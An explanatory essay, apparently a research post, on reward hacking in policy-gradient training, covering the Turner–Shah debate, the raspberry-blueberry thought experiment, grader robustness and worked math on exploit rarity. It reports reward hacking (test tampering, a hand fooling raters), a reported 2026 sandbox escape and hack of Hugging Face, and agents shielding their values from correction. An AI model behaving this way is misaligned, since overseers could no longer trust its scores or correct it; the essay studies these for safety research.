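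A comparison from the Chinese company DeepSeek is closer to the kind of training at issue here. A textbook chapter, *Knowledge distillation*, reports how two models of 32 billion parameters scored on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for American school students. DeepSeek trained one with reinforcement learning, and it got 47.0% right. The other learned by imitating answers from DeepSeek's much larger R1 model, with no reinforcement learning of its own, and got 72.6%. So a network of that size can do far better than the first model did after reinforcement learning. The competition score isn't the training reward, and the second model benefited from the computation that went into R1. But the result is what we would expect if a policy that learns from its own attempts misses good solutions it rarely tries.

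Shah wasn't persuaded that any of this matters. He said that treating gradient descent as a search for the lowest loss "feels like a decent first-order approximation", though he granted that one can construct exceptions, such as a loss landscape whose lowest point lies in a narrow valley surrounded by high ground. When Turner brought up distillation, Shah replied that he didn't really disagree with the details but couldn't see which conclusion they changed. He argued that if the history of updates determines whether an agent is safe, Turner should explain what history would give an agent good values rather than slightly wrong ones.

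Christiano similarly wanted to see the chisel account make better predictions about existing systems, such as language models, than the usual approach. Turner had already written that he would become more pessimistic if the account hadn't led to new, experimentally confirmed insights within about a year.

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger offered a more careful way to reason about loss. Training favours low loss, but it also has inductive biases, meaning that it reaches some solutions more easily than others that score equally well. Nobody knows exactly how the two trade off, so Hubinger assumes that a future model performs at a certain level and asks which way of reaching that level training would find most easily. Turner answered that we don't know that training selects for this combination of performance and ease either. He added that developers often stop training long before the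 loss reaches its minimum, to save computing power. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a report on AI systems that might scheme against their developers, frames the question in terms of "slack", meaning how far below the best possible score a policy can fall and still survive training.

I think Shah's question has a partial answer. If there is a lot of slack, we should be less confident that training will find a rare exploit, or replace good habits with reward-seeking for a tiny gain in score. But slack matters much less when an exploit turns up often and scores far above everything else in the batch.

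### The raspberry and the blueberry

Turner also argues that a clever enough agent could keep certain experiences out of its own training. He imagines an agent that has learned to like raspberries, which have earned it a reward of 1. Its trainers then put it in a maze that contains a blueberry worth 100. A search for the highest reward would choose the blueberry. But if the agent understands that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries in future and collect fewer raspberries, it stays away, because it cares about raspberries. If it never eats the blueberry, the expected update towards blueberries is zero, however large the reward.

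Byrnes finds this plausible for agents that plan ahead and learn as they go, and compares it to his own decision to avoid highly addictive drugs. One commenter, though, called Turner's agent a "bizarre combination" because it can predict how a reward would change it but doesn't use its predictions to get more reward. The commenter bet that EfficientZero, which learns a model of its environment and plans with it, would take the blueberry.

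Turner replied that people noticed that indulging a vice strengthens it long before they knew that brains have reward circuits. Another reader suggested that an agent like EfficientZero plans with a learned estimate of what is valuable, which may differ from the actual reward. The first commenter answered that EfficientZero corrects this estimate whenever it finds a better plan, and that it could never learn if it avoided every plan that would change the estimate, because every newly discovered good plan does so. Neither side reported an experiment.

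The agent might even eat the blueberry to preserve its preference for raspberries. If training keeps or discards whole policies according to their total reward, the agent should score as well as it can so that training keeps its policy. Byrnes thinks the right prediction depends on the algorithm. He associates eating the blueberry with updates at the end of each episode, which he compares to evolution, and avoiding it with continuous learning, which he compares to learning within a lifetime.

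Avoidance would protect bad values as well as good ones. Byrnes says he would be very unhappy if agents could lock in their values before those values were exactly what the programmers wanted. The argument also covers only agents that understand their training and can control what they try, so it doesn't apply to exploits that a simpler policy finds by chance.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

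Pope's most surprising evidence comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns only from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. Li (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on recordings with the wrong rewards, which in some cases were all zero and in others were the negatives of the true rewards. On many benchmark datasets the resulting policies were still safe and performed well.

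The explanation has two parts. Offline algorithms are usually pessimistic, which means they assume the worst about actions the recordings don't cover. This gives the policy an incentive, which Li calls a survival instinct, to stay close to the recorded behaviour over the long term. The recordings are also biased towards certain kinds of behaviour. For example, if recordings of a walking robot stop whenever it falls over, a policy that has to stay within them must keep walking, whatever the reward labels are. Li proves that under certain conditions on the data, offline learning finds a safe and nearly optimal policy from any reward in a given class, even if the true reward isn't in that class.

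This supports Pope's claim that the behaviour in the data can matter more than the reward. But it doesn't carry over to online training, where the policy learns from its own attempts, and Li notes that online methods are known to be sensitive to reward design. In the diamond example, suppose the recordings contain only honest plans that make 96, 100 and 104 diamonds, and someone reverses the sign of the rewards. An offline algorithm that sticks to the recorded plans will still make at least 96 diamonds. An online policy would also shift towards the plan that makes 96, but its next batch might include one that makes 90, and then one that makes 50. Each batch would shift the data towards fewer diamonds, until the policy made none.

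In online training, a KL penalty partly substitutes for pessimism. Without this penalty, little prevents a wrong reward from gradually changing the data the policy learns from.

### When the policy does find an exploit

Turner accepts that training reinforces the exploits a policy tries. He agreed that if an AI pressed its own reward button while exploring early in training, it would become more likely to press it again. He advised keeping the button away from the AI until it can foresee what pressing it would do, just as parents should keep cocaine out of a crib. He also told Christiano that an agent forced to wirehead will become a wireheader. He cares mainly about whether training goes well along the path it actually takes, and much less about how a grader would handle inputs that never come up.

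How reassuring this is depends on how often policies run into exploits. Turner discusses the problem in a dialogue with an imagined Hubinger, which the real Hubinger approved as a reasonable account of his view. In the dialogue's example, a trainer watches an AI through one-way glass and rewards it for reaching a gold coin at the end of a maze. The AI could in principle replace the window with a screen showing a fake success. Turner says the existence of this trick isn't a problem in itself, because an AI that wants gold coins has no reason to look for it. The imagined Hubinger grants that this is technically right but says designers should worry in practice, and points to the simulated hand that learned to hover in front of the camera. Turner says he disagrees about that case too, but leaves it for another time. Whatever the hand's policy was trying to do, it came across hovering during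 training, and the raters' approval made hovering more common.

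## A middle view: the grader must be right wherever training goes

Turner accepts that training strengthens an exploit once the policy has tried it, and Shah wants a grader that is robust during training. They come close to agreeing on a requirement called on-trajectory robustness, which means that the grader correctly judges the outputs training produces, even if it would misjudge others. This is weaker than requiring the grader to withstand every conceivable plan, which neither of them asks for. How much weaker depends on which outputs training produces, and the grader's scores influence that.

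### Errors that happen and errors that could happen

The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner pressed Turner on this point in an online discussion. Steiner distinguished two kinds of input that a grader has never seen. Some have no good reason to occur, such as a sequence of flashing lights and clicks that brainwashes people into enjoying kicking puppies. Others are unsurprising, such as a series of videos that teaches knitting. He worried about the unsurprising ones, because an agent in training encounters them all the time.

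Steiner gave mundane examples: the grader might misclassify certain stones, the software might freeze for a few minutes, or someone might accidentally show the agent cubic zirconia. He thought such errors could gradually shift an agent's values, much as people revise a political belief when the culture around them changes.

Turner answered that even if designers must reward every diamond-related situation carefully until the AI can steer its own training, this is "extremely different" from a guarantee about every situation that might have arisen. When Steiner spoke of "unintended optima" of the reward function, Turner replied that what matters is the score the grader gives to things that happen, not whether a situation is an optimum. The policy-gradient formula supports this, but the errors Steiner described all happen too, so the reply only narrows the list of errors to worry about.

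Turner's gold-coin dialogue with his imagined Hubinger reaches a similar conclusion. The trainer's rewards are equally consistent with an AI that wants gold coins and one that wants to touch any metal disk. The imagined Hubinger expects designers to need more reward data to rule out silver coins and perhaps to discourage deception. Turner mostly accepts this version, which he calls "pretty lax". But he notes that if the rewards can't distinguish between the two AIs, the network's inductive biases must determine which one training produces.

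### How right the grader has to be

Christiano commented on a draft of Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* that reward doesn't have to capture value exactly. It could be enough for the two to correlate so closely on reachable states that the agent can't predict where they differ.

The update formula shows why predictability matters. Write the score as R = V + e, where V is the output's true value and e is the grader's error. The average update is the one a perfect grader would give, plus the average of α · e · ∇ log π(y | x). If e averages zero for every output, the extra term is zero, and the errors only make training noisier. This also holds if e averages the same constant for every output, because a constant acts like the baseline b. So a rater who is equally likely to score 10 diamonds too high or too low doesn't bias training, but one who adds 10 diamonds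 to every plan involving sparkly stones repeatedly pushes the policy towards those plans.

Turner relies on this tolerance when he imagines people training an AI to like diamonds by rewarding it 50 to 1,000 times for approaching them. He thinks it is fine if someone accidentally rewards the wrong thing, as long as it doesn't happen too often. A grader that always mistakes cubic zirconia for diamond is more dangerous, because its errors add up.

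Christiano's condition covers more than Turner's because reachable states include ones the policy hasn't visited yet. A reward-seeking agent that can predict that the grader will make an error in such a state has a reason to go there. How much the grader must get right therefore depends partly on the motive that training is producing, which the designers don't know.

Another researcher, Daniel Ziegler, described the goal to Turner as two guarantees. Designers should be able to grade every possible training situation that the AI can understand, and the AI should make at least a non-catastrophic decision in every possible situation after training. Ziegler drew on Christiano's *Low stakes alignment*, which considers a setting where no single decision can do much harm. Developers in that setting can tolerate mistakes on unfamiliar inputs because they can keep collecting data and retraining. Christiano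 concludes that the main difficulty left is "constructing a good enough objective" and arguing that it is easy enough to optimize, so most of the remaining work is in getting the grader right.

Turner thinks both guarantees are too strong. He says that probably no human has ever been disposed to behave adequately in every possible situation, and that even Gandhi would go on a killing spree in some. He would rather have an AI that starts out nice, wants to stay nice, and so avoids the situations that would corrupt it.

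Carlsmith gives a more recent version in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025). He wants accurate evaluation on the inputs that developers can safely use in training, followed by good behaviour on the dangerous inputs that the AI will actually meet, though not on all possible ones. For comparison, he is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, even though the friend has never had the chance. He also allows for some grading errors, because an AI rewarded in training for cheating on tasks won't necessarily try to take over the world, though he considers that question open.

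### A grader that goes wrong without changing

A policy's outputs change as it learns, so a grader that starts out right can become wrong. Suppose the diamond grader counts any stone that sparkles enough. In a day, the policy can cut 10 diamonds or mould 100 glass beads, which it then polishes. At first it polishes badly, so only six of the diamonds and none of the beads sparkle enough. A diamond plan scores 6 and a bead plan scores 0. Training favours diamonds, as it should, but it also favours careful polishing, because well-polished diamonds score higher.

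Many batches later, all 10 diamonds pass. But the policy has become so good at polishing that one bead in five also passes, so a bead plan scores 20. If a batch contains 99 diamond plans and one bead plan, the bead plan gets a weight of +10 and each diamond plan about −0.1. In the same batch at the start of training, the bead plan would have had a weight of −6. The grader has not changed, but it now favors the bead plan because the policy has become better at polishing, a skill the grader was right to reward.

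Checking the early outputs would not have caught this, because the grader ranked all of them correctly. Checking the later ones might miss it too. If one plan in a hundred uses beads, someone who inspects 20 plans at random has only an 18% chance of seeing one. Inspecting the highest-scoring plans would work much better.

The early training gives some protection, because each negative weight makes bead plans rarer. If they are down to one in a million by the time the polishing is good enough, the next 100,000 plans have only about a 10% chance of including one. The result depends on whether the policy stops trying beads before it gets good at polishing them.

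Carlsmith worries that developers may not notice when their ability to evaluate starts to fall behind, and will then reinforce bad behaviour. He doubts, for instance, that even a giant team of average crowd workers could evaluate research in string theory.

Beren Millidge is more pessimistic. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), he argues that the behaviour that designers want is usually only "metastable" under an imperfect reward, like a ball resting in a small dip on a hillside. Patching the grader deepens the dip, but longer and more complicated tasks offer more ways out of it, and stronger policies explore more of them. He grants that some exploits are too remote for ordinary training to reach, as Turner argued about AlphaStar's hypothetical glitch.

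### Getting the early stages right

Turner responds to the problem of a changing policy by arguing that the grader's errors late in training may not matter. Once an AI is superintelligent, it could secretly set its learning rate to zero or choose its own scores, and the designers' grader would then have no effect. He would therefore concentrate on early and middle training, when it is also easier to supervise the AI and study its internals. He says this reasoning supports his conclusion but doesn't prove it. It also implies that designers must correct bad values before they become fixed, since Turner accepts that a clever AI could avoid the updates that would correct them afterward.

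This argument has a timing problem. A policy may stumble on exploits, as the simulated hand did, long before it understands its training well enough to stop those exploits from changing it. The grader has to be right until then, and nobody knows how long that will be.

Developers might instead stop training an AI's values before it learns to value the reward's mistakes. Byrnes examines this idea in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) for a future AI, modelled on the brain, in which one learning algorithm improves its knowledge and another adjusts its desires to fit the reward. The longer the second algorithm runs, the better the desires fit the reward, including its mistakes. Developers could switch off that algorithm and let the AI keep learning about the world.

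Byrnes sees two dangers in stopping. The AI's desires would depend on what it happened to learn first, which makes them hard to predict. He worries more that its concepts may not hold up in new circumstances. An AI that values "human flourishing" has learned a loose bundle of associations, and a new technology might fit some of them and clash with others. A person would settle the matter by consulting their own moral reactions, but the AI might have nothing similar to consult. One commenter objected that models such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar cases, using moral intuitions they picked up in training. Byrnes had replied to a similar objection in the essay. He thinks a language model's good judgement about strange science-fiction scenarios is weak evidence, because the internet is full of science fiction.

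There may also be no good moment to stop training. Byrnes expects an AI to learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because the former is tied more directly to how people visibly react. In that case, careful grading early in training helps only if the grader can already tell the two apart.

Byrnes prefers to block some updates and allow others, which he believes is how human compassion works. In his account, part of the brain learns to recognise other people's feelings only when those people are physically present. People can therefore harm someone far away, suffer no consequences, and still not unlearn their compassion. An AI's designers could do the equivalent by skipping updates wherever the grader is unreliable, but they would have to know where that is. Byrnes doesn't offer a plan and describes the choice between too much training and too little as "pick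 your poison". A reader added that an AI could have both problems at once.

### Improving the grader along the way

Shah would rather keep the grader ahead of the policy. The grader could read all the reasoning behind a plan, or even the AI's entire training history. If the diamond grader could see that the policy had ordered a tonne of glass, it wouldn't mistake well-polished glass for diamond. Shah adds that a good grader would reject any plan to make the AI much more intelligent without improving the grader to match.

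Turner objects that such a grader would have to judge correctly every plan the AI is smart enough to consider. This objection is strong against a grader-optimizer but weaker against a grader used in training, which only has to judge the plans the policy tries. Shah also argues that an AI with its own values would still need a grader after training to be safe, because it might damage those values as it became smarter, just as many people might damage theirs if they could edit their own brains.

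The AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton have proposed a reward function that adapts during training. Users would say how satisfied they are, and the system would use their answers to adjust the reward and correct any misalignment. Byrnes replies in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that the plan won't work, because an AI rewarded for good feedback can get more of it by forcing people to give it. Updating the grader helps only as long as the AI can't corrupt the source of the updates.

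Millidge would train the reward model against the policy, so that both improve together. He expects this to work for a while, but thinks the policy has a lasting advantage because it can get unlimited scores from the reward model, while the reward model learns what people want from a limited supply of human judgements. This approach could still work for a long time if each judgement generalizes far enough.

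Millidge also thinks many present failures have simpler causes. In a 2026 incident, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and hacked an outside company, Hugging Face. They had apparently received impossible tasks, some with necessary files missing. Millidge says any language model could have identified this hacking as wrong, but that this information never reached the grader. He suggests letting a model appeal when it judges a task impossible. The model would attach evidence, such as proof that a file is missing, and estimate the appeal's chance of success. Training would reward accurate estimates, so exaggerating would not increase the model's reward.

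### When every rewarded answer is honest

Even a grader that is right about every answer may not prevent cheating. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Turner gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each came with an incorrect test. A prompt encouraged the model to pass the tests by any means, and 28% of its solutions included special code to pass particular tests. The researchers removed these solutions and trained the model on the 146 honest ones that remained, without the prompt that had encouraged cheating. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated more often than before training. When they kept the prompt in the training data, it cheated less.

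The likely reason is that the solutions included the model's reasoning. In about a third of the reasoning texts, the model stated an intention to pass the tests, and in a fifth it pointed out that a test was wrong. Training strengthened these thoughts along with the honest code. The result fits Turner's view that reward reinforces the thinking that came before it, and suggests that a grader has to be right about the reasoning as well as the answer. But the effect depended on changing the prompt between writing the solutions and training on them, and the researchers say this is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. The same data made GPT-4.1 cheat less, since it already cheated a lot before training.

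A commenter suggested following this with ordinary reinforcement learning that filters out every cheating answer. If the model kept cheating, that would be evidence that early training has lasting effects, as Turner's argument requires. A more direct test would train two copies of a model, each with a careful grader for half the time and a flawed one for the other half, but in opposite orders. Turner should expect less cheating from the copy that had the careful grader first. If that copy learns to cheat anyway under the flawed grader, designers need to keep the grader careful later in training too.

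To test Shah's proposal, experts could regularly examine a policy's highest-scoring outputs as it improves and record how often the grader overrated them. If better information keeps that rate steady without requiring ever more human labour, the grader is keeping up with the policy. A rising rate would support Millidge's view. Neither experiment would fully settle Turner's case for early training, though, because a small model may not understand its training well enough to protect its values.

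## How close the policy-gradient update comes to argmax

Which grader errors matter depends on which outputs training reaches and how fast. These questions have exact answers for a policy that makes a single choice from a fixed list of outputs. In the simplest such policy, each output has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and the policy picks each output with probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. Language models use the same rule, called softmax, to choose each piece of text, but their logits come from a network that all outputs share.

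### Tilting the starting probabilities

The natural policy gradient is a version of the policy gradient that measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities, not the parameters. Suppose the algorithm knows every output's score, so that chance plays no part. For a single choice, as Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, set out, each step then simply adds η · r(a) to the logit of output a, where r(a) is its score and η is the step size. Adding to a logit multiplies the probability, so after t steps:

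π_t(a) ∝ π_0(a) · exp(η · t · r(a))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and π_0 is the starting policy. If one output scores one point higher than another, its odds relative to the other grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, each time η · t rises by one. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) identifies this update as multiplicative weights, a classical learning algorithm. For tasks with several decisions, *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives a similar formula whose exponent is the sum of an action's values under each successive policy. Those values change as the policy learns, so the simple form above holds only for a single choice.

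As η · t grows, the highest-scoring output ends up with nearly all the probability, however rare it was at first. A single very large step has almost the same effect. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (Barua and Khodadadian, 2026) notes that the update approaches a greedy choice of the best action as the step size goes to infinity, and that a finite step never reduces an output's probability to zero. Because the update multiplies existing probabilities, it also can't raise one that starts at zero. But softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so for a language model the limit is an argmax over every output it could write.

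A KL penalty leads to the same formula. Suppose developers want the policy q with the highest average score minus β times its KL divergence from the starting policy. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the answer from an identity that comes to this:

average score − β · KL(q‖π_0) = β · log Z − β · KL(q‖π*)

Here π*(a) = π_0(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Z must be finite, which it always is if the scores have an upper limit. The term β · log Z doesn't depend on q, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical policies, so the best choice of q is π*. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gets the same result by calculus.

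A penalty of weight β therefore stops the tilting at the policy that natural-gradient training without a penalty passes through when η · t = 1/β. As β shrinks to zero, the penalized problem becomes ordinary maximization, and *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) specifies that this maximization covers only actions that the starting model might take.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads the formula as Bayes's rule, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies this reading to scores from both human preferences and automatic checks. In these terms, an exploit is an output with strong but false evidence from the grader. A smaller β gives that evidence more weight.

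### An exploit that starts at one in a million

Suppose a model answers a question well one time in ten and poorly almost all the rest of the time. The grader scores good answers 1 and poor ones 0. One answer in a million is a worthless exploit that scores 2. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can treat all the good answers as one output and all the poor ones as another.

Argmax search always returns the exploit. Best-of-16 returns it about 1.6 times in 100,000, and best-of-a-million about 63% of the time. Exact natural-gradient training changes the proportions as follows:

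| η · t | Good answers | Poor answers | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 5.7% | 0.14% |
| 6.9 | 98.1% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 11.5 | 50% | under 0.01% | 50% |
| 15 | 3% | under 0.01% | 97% |

The exploit starts out 100,000 times rarer than good answers, and the ratio of exploits to good answers grows by a factor of e for each unit of η · t. The two are equally common when η · t reaches 11.5, the natural logarithm of 100,000. The average score rises throughout, but the share of good answers peaks at about 98% and then collapses. Researchers use the term overoptimization for the stage where the score still rises while true quality falls.

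In this example, a KL penalty with β = 0.2 would hold the policy at η · t = 5, where the exploit is still rare. With β = 0.067, the best policy under the penalty would use the exploit 97% of the time. To choose a safe β, a developer would need to know roughly how rare the exploit is and how much the grader overrates it.

### The plain gradient and rare outputs

The basic policy-gradient formula, applied to softmax, is much slower to raise a rare output. It changes an output's logit mainly when the policy produces that output, so its average effect is proportional to the output's probability. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the average change in the logit of output a per step as:

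η · π(a) · (r(a) − average score)

At the start of the example, the average score is about 0.1, so the update raises the logit of the good answers by 0.09η and the logit of the exploit by 0.0000019η. The exploit scores twice as high, but the logit of the good answers grows about 47,000 times faster.

Suppose first that the model can't write good answers, so the exploit competes only with poor ones. With the natural gradient, the exploit becomes as common as poor answers when η · t reaches 6.9. With the plain gradient, η · t must reach about 250,000, even though this calculation uses exact averages and gives the exploit its proper weight at every step. The plain gradient's time is roughly 1/(4p), where p is the exploit's starting probability, so an exploit ten times rarer takes ten times as long.

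The exploit takes far longer still when good answers are available. They spread first and raise the average score to nearly 1. Meanwhile the exploit's share falls from one in a million to about one in 13 billion, and the exploit takes over only when η · t reaches about 15 billion. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. If a middling output starts out much more likely than the best one, the plain gradient first concentrates on the middling output, and the resulting delay can be arbitrarily long.

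The delay can be large even when no action starts with a very low probability. Mei and colleagues ran plain policy gradient with exact gradients on three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the best action started at 5% probability and the second-best at 1%, the policy came close to the optimum within 100 iterations. When they swapped those two percentages, the policy first settled on the second-best action and took more than 7,000 iterations to leave it. In tasks with many decisions, the delay can grow exponentially. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a case in which the best action's logit keeps falling early in training.

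This slowness protects designers when the highest-scoring output is an exploit, though researchers usually describe it as a defect because it keeps a policy from finding the best behaviour. It is unclear how much of this protection applies to language models. Their outputs share parameters, so reinforcing good answers can also raise the probability of an exploit that resembles them. Mei and colleagues also note that researchers often interpret PPO, a widely used training algorithm, as a form of natural gradient.

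### Learning from samples

A real training run scores only the outputs it samples. Suppose a run consists of 200 batches of 256 answers, or 51,200 in all. If the exploit stays at its starting rate of one in a million, the run has about a 5% chance of producing it at least once. One appearance may not be enough to make the exploit common, because an update that tripled its probability would still leave it at three in a million.

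Sampling also undermines the natural gradient's speed. To get the right update on average, the sampled version divides the drawn output's score by that output's probability and treats every other score as zero. In the example, the exploit's logit would stay the same in 999,999 of a million draws and rise by two million times η in the other. Mei and colleagues prove that this version can converge on any output, including a bad one, because drawing an output makes it more likely to be drawn again. The sampled plain gradient converges on the highest-scoring output, but slowly.

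They also prove that this trade-off is unavoidable for an algorithm with no outside information about which output is best. If the algorithm is certain to end up with the highest-scoring output, its shortfall can't shrink faster than in proportion to 1/t, and if it converges faster, it must sometimes settle on the wrong output. The proof assumes a single choice and noiseless scores. In that setting, training on samples can't combine the certainty of argmax search with the speed of the exact natural gradient.

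The picture changes if the exploit starts at one in a thousand:

| | Exploit starts at one in a million | Exploit starts at one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Argmax search returns it | always | always |
| Best-of-16 returns it | 0.0016% of the time | 1.6% of the time |
| Best-of-a-million returns it | 63% of the time | practically always |
| η · t for it to match good answers, exact natural gradient | 11.5 | 4.6 |
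| η · t for it to take over, exact plain gradient | about 15 billion | about 14,000 |
| Chance that 51,200 samples at the starting rate include it | 5% | practically 100% |

The run would now produce the exploit about 51 times even if the exploit's rate never rose, with about a 92% chance of producing it at least once in the first ten batches. Under the exact natural gradient, the share of good answers never exceeds about 62%. Turner's argument that training misses remote exploits and Shah's argument that training reinforces the exploits it samples can both be right, because they can apply to exploits of different rarity.

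The size of the grader's mistake also matters. Many graders can only pass or fail an answer, so they can't score a wrong answer above a correct one. *SimHack* (2026) records training runs on 992 programming problems in which a model could either solve the problem or overwrite the tests that checked its solution. If both earn the same score, the tilting formula leaves the odds between them unchanged. Under the exact natural gradient, a model that starts out 100,000 times as likely to solve a problem as to tamper with its tests would keep that ratio. But if the model can't solve the problem, tampering is the only way to pass, and training can push its probability toward 1.

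### Reaching an exploit in two steps

Suppose the exploit combines two tricks, and the starting model tries each one independently in one answer out of a thousand, so both appear together in one answer out of a million. If only the combination raises the score, a run of 51,200 samples probably won't include it.

But suppose the first trick alone earns a score of 1.5. At the starting rate, that trick will appear about 51 times in the run, which may be enough for training to make it routine. Once it is routine, one answer in a thousand will contain both tricks. If half the run is left, the remaining 25,600 samples should include about 26 full exploits.

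The intermediate reward doesn't help best-of-n, which always draws from the starting model, where the full exploit's probability remains one in a million. With the same number of samples, training can therefore reach an exploit that best-of-n would almost certainly miss. The exact natural gradient doesn't need the intermediate reward, because it is computed from every answer's score. The one-trick answers slightly delay the exploit under this update, because it has to overtake them as well, which happens when η · t is 13.8.

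AlphaStar's hypothetical glitch was hard to find because it gave no reward until the last of 300 actions. If the game had given a small reward for each correct action, training might have gradually learned the whole sequence.

Policy-gradient training can also stall at an intermediate reward. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to follow two instructions in the same answer. One grader gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was noticeably easier at the start, the model could end up following only that one under partial credit, but it learned to follow both under all-or-nothing grading. When the instructions were about equally easy, both graders tended to work. In some cases, partial credit succeeded and all-or-nothing grading failed.

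Whether a rewarded step helps depends partly on how training on it affects the next step. In Shang and colleagues' mathematical model, each output has features that it may share with others. If the middling output and the best one have similar features, making the first more likely doesn't necessarily stop the policy from reaching the second, but if their features are opposed, the policy may never reach the best output. The two-trick exploit is the favourable case because the full exploit contains the first trick.

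### What the update learns from the grader

The policy-gradient algorithm never differentiates through the grader, because the score only multiplies the step. If an answer scores 2, the algorithm receives that score but no information about which change to the answer would have raised it to 3. An attacker with access to a reward model's internals can get that information and use it to work towards inputs that no sensible writer would produce.

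Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ran such an attack on Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. They used a gradient-guided search over sequences of up to 133 tokens (word fragments). The best sequence they found scored 2.24, while text from their starting policy, the language model Llama 2-chat, averaged 0.33. But Llama 2-chat would write that sequence with a probability of about one in 10^582.

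A policy that used this sequence in 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama 2-chat, and its average score would rise by only about 0.02. With the same divergence, a policy could always give an answer that Llama 2-chat writes once in 630,000 attempts. So a direct search of the reward model can find errors that training has almost no chance of encountering and that a KL penalty strongly discourages the policy from using.

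A successful attack on a grader's internals is poor evidence about what training will do to the grader, though training may still find other exploits by trial and error.

### Graders that nobody could exploit

In the worked example, the grader makes one large error. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study when designers can build a grader whose errors never reward worse behaviour. They call a grader hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the average score while lowering the average true value, and unhackable otherwise.

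Their main theorem covers all policies, including those that choose at random. It says that a grader is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in order of true value or gives them all the same score. Ranking all outputs correctly isn't enough. Suppose three answers are really worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and the grader scores them 1, 0.6 and 0. A policy that gives the best answer 55% of the time and the worst one otherwise has a true value and a score of 0.55. Switching to a policy that always gives the middle answer raises the score to 0.6 but lowers the true value to 0.5.

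The theorem depends on a policy's average score being a weighted average of the scores of its actions. If score isn't proportional to value, small changes to the weights can reveal the mismatch. The theorem applies to every set of policies with some "volume", including the set of policies within a given distance of the best score. Designers therefore can't avoid the problem by considering only well-trained policies.

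This result doesn't apply to finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any of three equally valuable rooms. A grader that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, because no change that raises its score reduces the number of clean rooms. A grader that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher score for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

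The theorem assumes a finite environment, and Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability "arguably too strict". Under it, a grader can count as hackable for giving a low score to an extremely valuable behaviour, even if training would never discover that behaviour. They stress that a hackable grader won't necessarily be hacked. So the theorem supports the critics' view that nearly every realistic grader rewards the wrong thing in some cases, but it doesn't show how likely training is to find those cases.

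Skalse and colleagues reach conclusions close to Turner's. They suggest treating learned rewards as aids to training rather than as specifications to optimize, and say developers should check the resulting policy before using it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to on-trajectory robustness. It requires a grader's scores to correlate with true value on a base policy's behavior, but lets the two differ without limit in states that policy rarely or never reaches.

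### Stopping before the true value falls

Developers who can't avoid using an imperfect grader can try to stop training in time. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains geometrically why a grader can be a good guide early in training and a bad one later. Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation. In a finite environment, all the possible points form a solid with flat faces. The score and the true value each increase in a fixed direction through this solid. If the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees, moving in the score's direction also raises the true value. Eventually the policy reaches a face and can't continue in that direction. It then slides along the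 face in whatever direction still raises the score, and that direction may lower the true value.

Karwowski and colleagues found that the true value rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments, which used small simulated environments and pairs of randomly generated rewards. They computed the policies with value iteration, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often training on samples goes wrong.

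The paper also derives a rule for when to stop training. Training should end once the score gained per unit of distance moved falls below a threshold, which depends on the largest angle that the designers think possible between score and true value. The rule guarantees that the true value won't fall, but only if the real angle is no larger than the designers assumed. In the experiments it prevented every drop, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the attainable reward, depending on the environment.

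The good-answer example shows how cautious the rule is. If each group of answers counts as one output, the angle is exactly 90 degrees, because the grader's mistaken preference for the exploit cancels out its correct preference for good answers. A designer who knew only the angle would have to stop at once, even though exact natural-gradient training could have raised the share of good answers from 10% to 98% before things went wrong. The angle gives the exploit the same weight as any other output, however rarely the model writes it.

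### KL penalties and very large errors

A KL penalty does take rarity into account, since it is larger when training makes a rarer output common. Kwa and colleagues ask whether this is enough to control the grader's errors. They write the score as the true value plus an error, and find that the answer depends on how quickly large scores become rare in the starting model's outputs. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential in x, and light-tailed otherwise.

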